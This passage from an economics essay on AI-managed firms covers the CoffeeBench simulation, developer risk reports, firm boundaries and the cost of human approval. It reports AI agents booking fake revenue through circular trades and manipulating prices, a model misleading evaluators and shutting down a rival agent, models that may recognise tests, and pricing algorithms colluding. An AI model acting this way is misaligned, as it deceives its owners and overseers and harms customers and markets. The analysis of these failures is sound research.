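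Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they deal with different customers and learn different things. If *ρ* is the correlation between the losses of any two branches, the variance of the total loss in this example is

99 × (1 + 99*ρ*)

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 33. Splitting the branches between two unrelated models would cut the chance of losing 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but it would double the chance of losing at least 500, to 2 per cent. Splitting therefore helps only a company that can survive a loss of 500.

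If a human director had to approve each new policy before it reached the branches, the risk of a mistake affecting every branch at once would fall by the share of mistakes the director caught. Testing each policy in three branches first might work as well, without needing a human. Human chief executives also make mistakes that affect every branch at once. AI copies have an advantage, because once somebody finds the fault, one correction fixes all hundred copies.

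A dishonest human branch manager normally has to worry about honest colleagues. But if one copy of an AI would falsify its accounts under certain conditions, the other copies probably would too, including one that works as the auditor. Giving two copies of the same model different job titles would therefore provide little of the separation between management and control that Fama and Jensen recommend.

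### Six coffee firms run by AI

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, put AI managers under the kind of pressure that leads people to falsify accounts. It simulated a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each firm was run by an AI agent that tried to maximise the firm's net income and could message or trade with any of the others. Every firm started with $7,000 in cash, paid fixed daily costs and had to sell its coffee before it expired. A firm that ran out of cash went bankrupt.

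In the main test, each of eight models in turn ran one roaster for 90 simulated days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Sugiura and colleagues compared the models with a baseline, which was a fixed, hand-written policy. It set prices from costs and recent market prices, stocked up for a festival and paid its invoices on time. The figures below are averages of three runs. The fees are real money, and everything else is simulated.

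| Manager of the roaster | Net income | Compared with the baseline | Gross margin | AI fees per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | +$12,762 | 52% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | +$11,206 | 40% | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | +$2,414 | 24% | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | +$1,877 | 29% | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | +$396 | 28% | $60 |
| Rule-based baseline | $3,163 | – | 34% | – |
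| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | −$519 | 23% | $38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | −$692 | 18% | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | −$3,373 | 8% | $20 |
| A policy of doing nothing | −$2,806 | −$5,969 | 0% | – |

The two leaders earned 4.5 to 5 times as much as the baseline, but only about half of Sugiura and colleagues' optimistic estimate of what a roaster could have earned. The order in the middle of the table means little, because the baseline's results had a standard deviation of $3,475 and Claude Opus 5.5 earned $12,194 when it worked through different software.

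Claude Sonnet 5.5 won largely by bargaining. It offered farmers 15 per cent less than they asked, while the other models offered 2 to 9 per cent less. It paid about $4 a kilo, and the other models paid $5 to $7. The two farmers together earned only $3,100 in Sonnet's runs. All six firms together earned $44,000, compared with $54,300 when GPT-6 Astra ran the roaster. This lower total is not an agency cost to the roaster's owner, because agency costs measure only how well a manager serves the principal.

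The results also complicate the idea that AI doesn't shirk. Models have a setting, chosen by the customer or the supplier, for how much they reason before they act. On its lowest setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $3,705 instead of $15,925, while its fees fell from $42 to $7. Fees were a poor guide to effort, since GPT-6 Astra cost slightly more on its low setting and earned less than a third as much. Less reasoning didn't always reduce earnings, as Kimi K3.1 Pro earned more on low.

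None of the eight models traded with the rival roaster or messaged it during these runs. Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. In the prompt, they warned that the board would replace a manager who missed the target and would ignore profit and every other measure. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four models took turns running the other. The researchers told neither manager about the other's target.

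Several pairs responded with circular trades, in which two firms sell each other the same goods at an inflated price so that both can report the revenue. Two GPT-6 Astra managers sold each other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue without earning anything. When GPT-6 Astra proposed a similar swap to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, Sonnet declined because the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

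A target of $8,000 in net income led to a stranger scheme. Under ordinary accounting, a firm records income from a sale when it delivers the goods, but the cost of stock it buys doesn't reduce its income until it sells or uses that stock. Two GPT-6 Astra managers each sold the other a kilo of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost, and each reported a profit of almost $12,000. One of them later turned down genuine orders from both retailers because filling them would have meant roasting the $12,000 kilo. Its neglect of real customers is an extreme case of Holmström and Milgrom's starved task.

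The scheme yields no gain if the firm has to mark its inventory down to recent market prices at the end of the period, which is called revaluation. The next table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which GPT-6 Astra and the rival roaster carried out an inflated circular trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net income target, no revaluation | Net income target, with revaluation |
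|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With revaluation in place, the two GPT-6 Astra managers manipulated the market price instead. Before the period ended, they stopped selling speciality coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

GPT-6 Astra was loyal in the sense that it followed the board's instructions, which made revenue the only goal and left the method to the manager. But a board normally sets a revenue target because it wants customers to buy more coffee, and this board got false figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 filled the gap in its instructions as an honest accountant would, though a dishonest owner would consider that disloyal.

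Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, removed the inflated trades. Since the prohibition worked as well as the warning, the models were probably following a clearer instruction rather than responding to the threat of an audit. Adding a sentence costs far less than a bonus scheme, but it works only if the owners think of the right one beforehand. With the sentence added, the agents pursued the target by legitimate means such as selling below cost, which would still hurt their owners.

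No human managers took part, so the experiment cannot show whether AI is more honest than people, who also commit accounting fraud when under pressure to meet targets. GPT-6 Astra made the proposals in every pairing, so the experiment also doesn't show what other models would have proposed on their own. Sugiura and colleagues note that AI managers had already colluded on prices and misled suppliers in simulated vending-machine businesses. A human director who glanced at the list of deals would have spotted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, but a simple automatic price check would have caught it too.

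### Who can vouch for an AI manager?

Owners have more to fear from a manager that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. AI developers look for this behaviour in their own models, and they have access to training methods and internal records that business customers lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low.

Six months earlier the rating had been "very low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* attributes the change to what Anthropic saw in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Its model Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work, and it shut down a competing agent. Exaggerating the quality of one's own work is an ordinary agency problem in human companies too. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company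 believes. If so, 30,000 clean trials would be much weaker evidence than the statistics suggest.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case in October 2026. It had earlier investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are still limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They judged the company's report much too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

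The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. After seeing examples that the public version leaves out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looks from outside. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has said its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

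All of this concerns catastrophes, while a shop owner worries about smaller and more frequent failures, which are easier to find by testing. But a company wants the most capable manager it can get, and the better an AI becomes at running the business, the less its limited ability is a reason to think it safe.

A human-controlled firm that uses the same AI models faces the same uncertainty about them, but it can require a human director to approve the AI's payments. Suppose the director costs $500,000 a year, including the director's own extravagances, and would stop half of all attempts by the AI to do something ruinous to a company worth $100 million. The director is then worth the money if the chance of such an attempt is above 1 per cent a year. Nobody can yet measure that chance for a capable AI manager well enough to say whether it is above 1 per cent.

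## Would AI make firms grow or shift their work to the market?

How many decisions a human director has to approve depends partly on how much of its work the company does itself. A café that buys its cakes from a bakery doesn't have to decide which bakers to hire or when to repair the ovens. Klein and Lien (2009), in *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy*, list three questions that Coase asked: why firms exist, what determines their boundaries and how they should organise themselves internally. AI bears on the second question because it could lead firms to do more of their work themselves or to buy more of it from others.

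### Make or buy

Buying a service costs more than its price, because the buyer has to find suppliers, compare them, negotiate, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. Economists call these extra expenses transaction costs. Doing the work inside the firm avoids most of them, but the firm then has to organise the work. Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

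Suppose organising a company's first activity costs $1 a week, the second $2, the third $3 and so on, because each addition makes the whole harder to manage. Arranging to buy any activity from a supplier costs $12 a week, and the work itself costs the same either way. The company does twelve activities itself and buys the rest.

AI then cuts the cost of organising by 60 per cent and the cost of using the market by 75 per cent. The tenth activity used to cost $10 to organise inside and $12 to buy, so the company did it itself. It now costs $4 inside and $3 on the market, so the company buys it. Only the first seven activities are still worth keeping inside, so the company has shrunk even though AI made it much cheaper to run.

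The next table keeps the 60 per cent fall in organising costs and varies the fall in market costs.

| Fall in the cost of using the market | New market cost | Activities kept in-house |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.00 | 15 |
| 60% | $4.80 | 12 |
| 75% | $3.00 | 7 |
| 90% | $1.20 | 3 |

If AI cuts the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm by the same percentage, the boundary between firm and market stays where it was. Coase made this point in a footnote about the telephone, which he said would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising. Someone who predicts giant firms because AI lowers the cost of coordination is considering only one of the two costs, as is someone who predicts that firms will dissolve because AI agents lower the cost of bargaining.

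### Specialised assets and ownership

Market costs also vary widely between purchases, and Oliver Williamson traced much of the variation to specialised assets. Suppose a supplier needs a $1 million mould to make a part for one factory, and the mould would fetch only $200,000 anywhere else. Once the supplier has bought it, the factory can threaten to leave unless the price drops, and the supplier will give up almost $800,000 before it prefers to sell the mould. A supplier who expects this behaviour, which Williamson called opportunism, will refuse to buy the mould or insist on a long and expensive contract. The threat disappears if the factory owns the mould, so Williamson expected firms to keep work that needs specialised assets in-house and buy standard goods and services from the market.

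AI could make some assets less specialised. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, point out that a company can now have a small software tool built for one purpose and throw it away afterwards, so it loses little by changing supplier. But they acknowledge that moving a company's central records to another system remains expensive and risky. An AI agent that has spent three years learning one customer's procedures may also be as specialised as a mould made for a single customer.

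Bringing work inside a firm also has a drawback, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed in papers from 1986 and 1990. They considered investments that no contract can specify, such as the effort of getting to know a neighbourhood. The owner of an asset holds the residual control rights over it and so has a stronger position when bargaining over the profits. Ownership therefore encourages the owner to invest, but it discourages people who work with the asset without owning it.

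*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this theory to a headquarters and two local managers, who might run a chain's cafés. The three split the profits by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined the business in random order. The managers cannot team up without headquarters. For each manager, the formula puts a weight of one third on what an investment adds to the whole chain, one sixth on what it adds when the manager works with headquarters alone, and one half on what it adds when the manager works independently.

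Suppose learning the neighbourhood's tastes takes a manager $1,500 worth of effort and raises the café's profit by $2,000 in all three situations. A manager who owns the café receives the full $2,000 and makes the effort. If headquarters owns it, the last half of the formula is zero because the manager has no café to run independently. The manager would receive only $1,000 and so doesn't make the effort, even though the gain in profit would exceed the $1,500.

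An AI branch manager might need no such reward. If developers can design agents that don't dislike work, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, headquarters can own every café and instruct the AI to study local tastes. That would remove one of the main disadvantages of a large firm. The firm would still need to reward human staff, as well as independent suppliers whose owners want a return on their investment.

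### The case for larger firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek thought that much useful knowledge was local and fleeting, such as which lorries were about to travel half empty, and that nobody could collect it in one place. In their model, if a café manager cannot pass on what they know to headquarters, the manager should own the café, because headquarters would gain nothing by owning it and would only weaken the manager's incentive.

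AI could make that knowledge transferable. It can turn paper archives into searchable records, and it can use recordings of people at work to learn skills they find hard to describe. It can also find patterns that no person would have noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, whose systems can use till records to reveal things about customers that only a local shopkeeper once knew.

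Once headquarters has the knowledge, it can coordinate the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the gain from coordination *λ*, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together. They write *α* for the share of that effort's value, before any such gain, that the manager could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

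*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Under this rule, if a manager could produce only a fifth as much alone, coordination must raise the value of the manager's effort by more than 60 per cent for central ownership to be the better arrangement. If the manager could do just as well alone, coordination must quadruple that value. The rule is stricter than necessary, because central ownership can also be better below the threshold when headquarters' own investments are valuable enough.

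Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. But much of the research they cite on concentration concerns older information technology, so it only indirectly supports a prediction about far more capable AI.

Hadfield and Koh give another reason AI could favor larger firms: agents produce records as they work, and a firm can use those records to improve them. A delivery company with a thousand vans learns faster than one with ten, and it can copy each improvement to every van at once. If this keeps lowering the cost of the next delivery, the larger company's advantage will keep growing. Earlier research found that extra data improved forecasts less and less, but Hadfield and Koh expect agents to go on improving. The argument also requires the company to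 keep what it learns to itself. If its AI supplier uses the records to improve a model that everyone can rent, the smaller company benefits too.

AI may also widen the range of things one firm does. Hadfield and Koh argue that skills an AI learns in one industry may carry over to another, and that cheaper coordination would let a company maintain many unrelated skills. They apply to AI a model that Chen, Elliott and Koh developed in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (2023) to explain internet conglomerates. In the model, firms compete using scarce capabilities, such as expertise in logistics. They can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that nobody holds, and an industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable. As different markets come to value more of the same capabilities, the range of possible sizes for the largest firm shifts upward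 abruptly.

A standard result about random networks shows how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose there are a million capabilities, and two are linked whenever they are worth more in the same firm. If each has 0.9 links on average, even the largest connected group contains a negligible share of the total. At 1.1 links, the largest group contains about 18 per cent, and at 1.5 about 58 per cent. Chen, Elliott and Koh's model has different rules, but if AI has a similar effect, an economy could look much the same for years and then consolidate quickly.

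Hoberg and Phillips find in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration* that American companies expanded into related activities over about 30 years, mostly through acquisitions and research, and that this raised their stock market value. Mergers of unrelated businesses have worked less well. *Firm Boundaries Matter* compares firms bought in diversifying mergers with firms whose planned mergers fell through. The acquired firms later produced fewer and less original inventions, mainly because their inventors became less productive, and the buyers moved some research out of the firm into alliances and joint ventures.

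AI inventors would not lose motivation after a takeover, so AI might reduce this penalty. But the penalty was larger in conglomerates that moved more money between divisions. If part of it came from headquarters funding the wrong projects, replacing human inventors with AI would not remove that part.

### The case for smaller firms

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to the café. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb observes that a franchise often writes its local procedures down in a manual, while headquarters holds the knowledge that is hard to copy, about marketing or supply chains. With capable AI, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does. That would raise Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *α*. If *α* went from 0.2 to 0.8, the coordination gain needed to guarantee that central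 ownership is better would rise from 60 to 240 per cent.

Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Online marketplaces already supply small sellers with logistics, payments and analysis, while the sellers make their own business decisions. All this depends on competing AI models remaining available, because a developer without competitors could charge small firms most of what they gained.

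Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, look at the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of using the market. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring suppliers are mostly office work, which AI agents may do at very low cost. An agent can request hundreds of quotes at once, or begin negotiating a holiday rental 18 months ahead. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to shift the boundary between making and buying considerably. They give no formula for how far it would shift and don't measure how much AI would save inside firms, so their argument more directly supports an increase in market trade than a decrease in company size.

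They also describe several ways in which the savings could disappear. If every buyer asks a hundred suppliers for a quote instead of five, each supplier has to answer twenty times as many requests to make the same number of sales. Something similar happens when job applicants use AI to write their letters and employers have to sort through many more of them. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. A marketplace may insist that customers use its own agent, which could steer them towards whatever earns the marketplace the most. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but that mostly didn't happen.

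*The Headless Firm* models the costs of working with many suppliers in more detail. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds software for this kind of business, imagine a firm organized like an hourglass. At the top, a person states what they want through an interface that adapts to the task. At the bottom, many specialist AI agents compete to do the work. A thin layer of shared technical standards between them connects the two and checks the results. The firm is "headless" because the part its users see is separate from the part that does the work, but somebody still sets its rules.

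Without common standards, each supplier's system may have to connect to every other. Fifty suppliers would then need 1,225 connections, but only fifty if each connects once to a shared standard. The remaining difficulty is checking the work. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves *k* suppliers as

*b·kᵞ* + *d·q·k²*

The first term covers checks on each supplier's own work. If the firm can reuse the same tests, *γ* is below 1 and the cost per supplier falls as suppliers are added. The second term covers contradictions between suppliers, and *q* measures how much their work depends on one another's. If *b* and *d* are 1 and *γ* is 0.5, going from four suppliers to sixteen raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4 when their work is independent (*q* = 0), and from 3.6 to 29.6 when *q* is 0.1. A firm could therefore buy market research from many separate agents far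 more easily than it could divide a bank's payment ledger among them, because every entry in the ledger has to agree with the others.

Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also cuts costs inside firms, by reducing the control loss that Williamson described. They expect this effect to be the larger one where knowledge is stable, as in manufacturing, logistics and routine processing, so companies there should grow. In law, medicine and software, keeping up with changes is expensive, but a specialist can spread the cost over many clients. If tracking new regulations costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 200 clients can do it for $5,000 each. Even if each client spends another $20,000 on finding and supervising the specialist, its total is $25,000, compared with $1 million for doing the work itself.

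This reasoning is weaker if the knowledge comes with the AI itself. A company could rent a general model that already covers the latest regulations, direct it like an employee, and do its legal research in-house without hiring a lawyer. Hadfield and Koh's point about skills carrying over between industries suggests that general models could replace many specialists. Klein and Wieczorek in effect reply that specialists will keep an advantage because they accumulate private records of how particular jobs go wrong. Whether firms buy more or less will depend heavily on how much those records add to a good general model.

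The table gives the main assumptions behind each of these arguments and some findings that would count against it.

| Argument | Main assumptions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger firms, because AI makes local knowledge transferable | Headquarters can use the knowledge, and branches gain from acting together | Companies that adopt AI widely give branches more freedom, or get smaller |
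| Larger firms, because they learn from more data | Costs keep falling with volume, and the firm keeps what it learns | Small firms with rented models match the costs of large ones |
| Broader firms, because many markets need the same capabilities | Capabilities are scarce, and holding many of them together is cheap | Markets come to share more capabilities, yet the largest firms grow only gradually or split up |
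| More buying, because agents reduce transaction costs | Agents are capable and loyal to the buyer | Extra screening and fraud checks use up the savings |
| Smaller firms in fast-changing fields, because standards make suppliers easy to combine | Tests are reusable, and suppliers' work is mostly independent | Each new supplier costs more to connect than the last, or checking costs per task climb as suppliers multiply |

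The last row contains Klein and Wieczorek's own predictions, which companies could check against their engineering records. So far there is only anecdotal evidence, such as reports that connecting a new tool through a shared standard takes little work.

### Which outcome favours AI-managed firms?

AI management is better suited to large firms, because a human director's work grows as a company does more for itself. Suppose a business has fifteen activities, and each requires 20 important decisions a week if the firm does it in-house but only two if the firm buys it, because the supplier makes the rest. At ten minutes per decision, a human director would spend 50 hours a week on decisions if the firm did everything in-house and five if it bought everything.

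| Activities in-house | Activities bought | Decisions a week | Director's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 7 | 8 | 156 | 26 hours |
| 2 | 13 | 66 | 11 hours |

The director of the first firm has to hire help, delay decisions or approve some without reading them. In the third firm, one person can keep real authority and still have most of the week free. The larger firm's decisions are also more likely to depend on one another, which suits an AI manager that can read more of the records.

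Busy markets therefore let small human-controlled firms survive by hiring AI services, but these firms gain no advantage over AI-managed rivals, which can hire the same services and accept a good offer at any hour. A human director can reduce delays by setting limits in advance, for instance by letting an agent sign any contract below $5,000. Many of the suppliers may be AI-managed, so a human-controlled design studio could prosper while AI-managed companies did its bookkeeping, purchasing and legal research.

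If Klein and Wieczorek are right about which industries will consolidate, AI-managed firms have their best chance in logistics and manufacturing, and small human-controlled firms have theirs in law, medicine and software. This is a guess about averages, and both groups have exceptions. A car maker can buy most of its parts from other firms, and a hospital cannot easily divide one patient's care among twenty suppliers.

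The small firm also has to be able to leave its suppliers. If moving its records and procedures to another AI service would cost $50,000, the current supplier can charge it almost that much extra before switching saves the firm money. A human director would still approve every important decision, but much of the profit from those decisions would go to the supplier.

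## What does a firm lose by keeping humans in charge of its decisions?

A firm that requires a human director's approval has to pay the director and wait for decisions, but the director may stop some of the AI's mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the firm's time approval takes up once AI has sped up its other work, and on whether people who check an AI's proposals improve them.

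### How much time approval takes

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a calculation has a limited effect, because the part that stays slow soon takes up most of the time. His arithmetic also works for companies. If a share *h* of a job's time is human and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

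Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 5 hours of human approval, and AI does the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster. The job now takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster, not 100. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 20 times faster. An AI-managed firm that skipped the approval would take 0.95 hours, so it could finish six jobs while its human-controlled rival finished one.

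But most companies also have to wait for customers to reply, lorries to arrive or concrete to set. Suppose 60 of the 100 hours go on customers, suppliers and physical work, 35 on work that AI speeds up 100 times, and 5 on approval. With AI the cycle takes 65.35 hours. Removing the approval cuts it to 60.35 hours, only 8 per cent less. The table repeats the calculation for other invented divisions of the 100 hours, always with 5 hours of approval.

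| Kind of work | Hours spent on the outside world | Cycle with AI and approval | Cycle with AI alone | Time saved by removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online pricing, bidding for advertisements | 0 | 5.95 | 0.95 | 84% |
| Software development | 20 | 25.75 | 20.75 | 19% |
| Running a shop or restaurant | 60 | 65.35 | 60.35 | 8% |
| Construction, drug trials | 90 | 95.05 | 90.05 | 5% |

A single company can belong in several rows. A supermarket may change its online prices every hour but needs a year to open a branch.

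Getting approval can take far longer than reading the request. A request that arrives on Friday evening may sit until Monday morning, so a ten-minute decision can delay work by more than 60 hours. Faster AI also produces more requests. In the simplest model of a queue, a director who takes ten minutes on average to read a request will answer it in an average of 10/(1 − *u*) minutes, where *u* is the share of the working day that the director is busy. A director who is busy 45 per cent of the time answers in about 18 minutes. If the number of requests doubles, the director is busy 90 per cent of the time and an answer takes 100 minutes. If it doubles again, requests arrive faster than the director can read them and the backlog keeps growing.

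### Prices that change by the hour

Economists' best field evidence on the speed of business decisions comes from pricing. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some could change prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week. The fastest had the lowest prices, and those on a weekly schedule charged roughly 30 per cent more for the same products.

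Brown and MacKay's model suggests that customers can pay more when some retailers change prices faster than others. If a slow retailer cuts its price, a fast rival undercuts it within the hour, so the slow retailer wins few customers and has little reason to cut. It keeps its price high, and the fast retailer sets a slightly lower price and takes much of the trade, without any collusion between them. In their simulation, this raised average prices by about 5 per cent compared with ordinary price competition, and the fastest retailers gained the most.

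Stephanie Assad and three co-authors studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by about 9 per cent at adopting stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where exactly two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

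Most of the gain seems to have come from softer competition, since better management, such as improved demand forecasting, should also have helped stations without local rivals. The timing fits too, since margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would give the algorithms time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms try too few prices, since forcing them to try more moves the market back towards competition.

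Humans controlled these retailers and petrol stations, since they chose the software, set its limits and could switch it off. A firm can therefore change prices hourly and keep a human in charge, as long as the human approves the pricing rule rather than each price. An AI-managed firm would gain only by changing the rule itself more quickly. Weaker competition also raises a firm's return on capital without lowering its unit cost, so the higher margins are poor evidence that machines manage better.

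### When reviewers fall behind

Approving a rule once doesn't work when each decision is different, as in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

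| Share of pull requests that received | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Human review slowed the work down, and the company dealt with the delay mostly by reviewing less. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to acceptance. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes by itself.

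In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a proposed code change or guide their review, while only 13 to 23 per cent let it write review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they have too many changes to read. AI review also creates some work, since 89 per cent of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid.

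*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches customers. It compares more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the change after developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the previous level |
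|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace any of the other. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays the same raises the final result by 21 per cent. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 per cent.

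These figures overstate what a firm loses by keeping humans in charge, because the human effort also includes testing, fixing and preparing a release. A firm could give that work to better AI and still keep a person in charge. Removing human reviewers also may not bring in more customers, even if it leads to more releases. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise by the available measures (ratings or downloads).

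AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone, so their internal figures are the closest measure of how much human involvement top models still need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In an earlier update, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks might have failed without it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a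 lot of effort to correct.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. Humans were involved in every area of the work. In an earlier report, Anthropic described human code review as its new constraint and cited Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

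According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, while staff in informal polls put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If both figures were right, Amdahl's formula would imply that AI had left about 48 per cent of the original work as slow as ever. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and some of that 48 per cent would be time spent waiting for computers to run experiments, which no change in management would remove. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would seriously hold up progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence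 METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of this.

### Does the human catch mistakes?

The delay would be justified if human approval made decisions better. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but the pattern weakens the case for human approval, because AI has since improved relative to people.

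Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky investigated the reasons in 2025 with an online fact-checking experiment. Participants who saw an AI's prediction gave it too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the prediction seemed certain. The best policy automated the cases where the AI's predictions were most certain and left the rest to people, who were shown the predictions. Almost all the benefit came from automating cases rather than from showing people the predictions.

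*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses another possible mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent. Suppose that, based on a sales report, the odds that a new product will succeed are 3 to 1. The AI reads the report and recommends a launch. A director who has read the same report and counts the recommendation as new evidence will put the odds at 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of success, when the evidence supports only 75 per cent.

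Even people who avoid these errors cannot simply average their view with the AI's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that things they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. It proves that a fixed rule for turning their forecasts into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the worst forecaster, unless the rule in effect always follows the same forecaster. Firms that know more about how the forecasts relate can often do better. Without that knowledge, a firm can safely have one party correct only the other's obvious errors. For example, a director could cancel a stock order for a branch that has closed and otherwise leave the AI alone.

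The same director can go from making the firm money to losing it money as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals a year. Each good one earns the firm $1,000 and each bad one loses it $10,000. The director stops half of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones.

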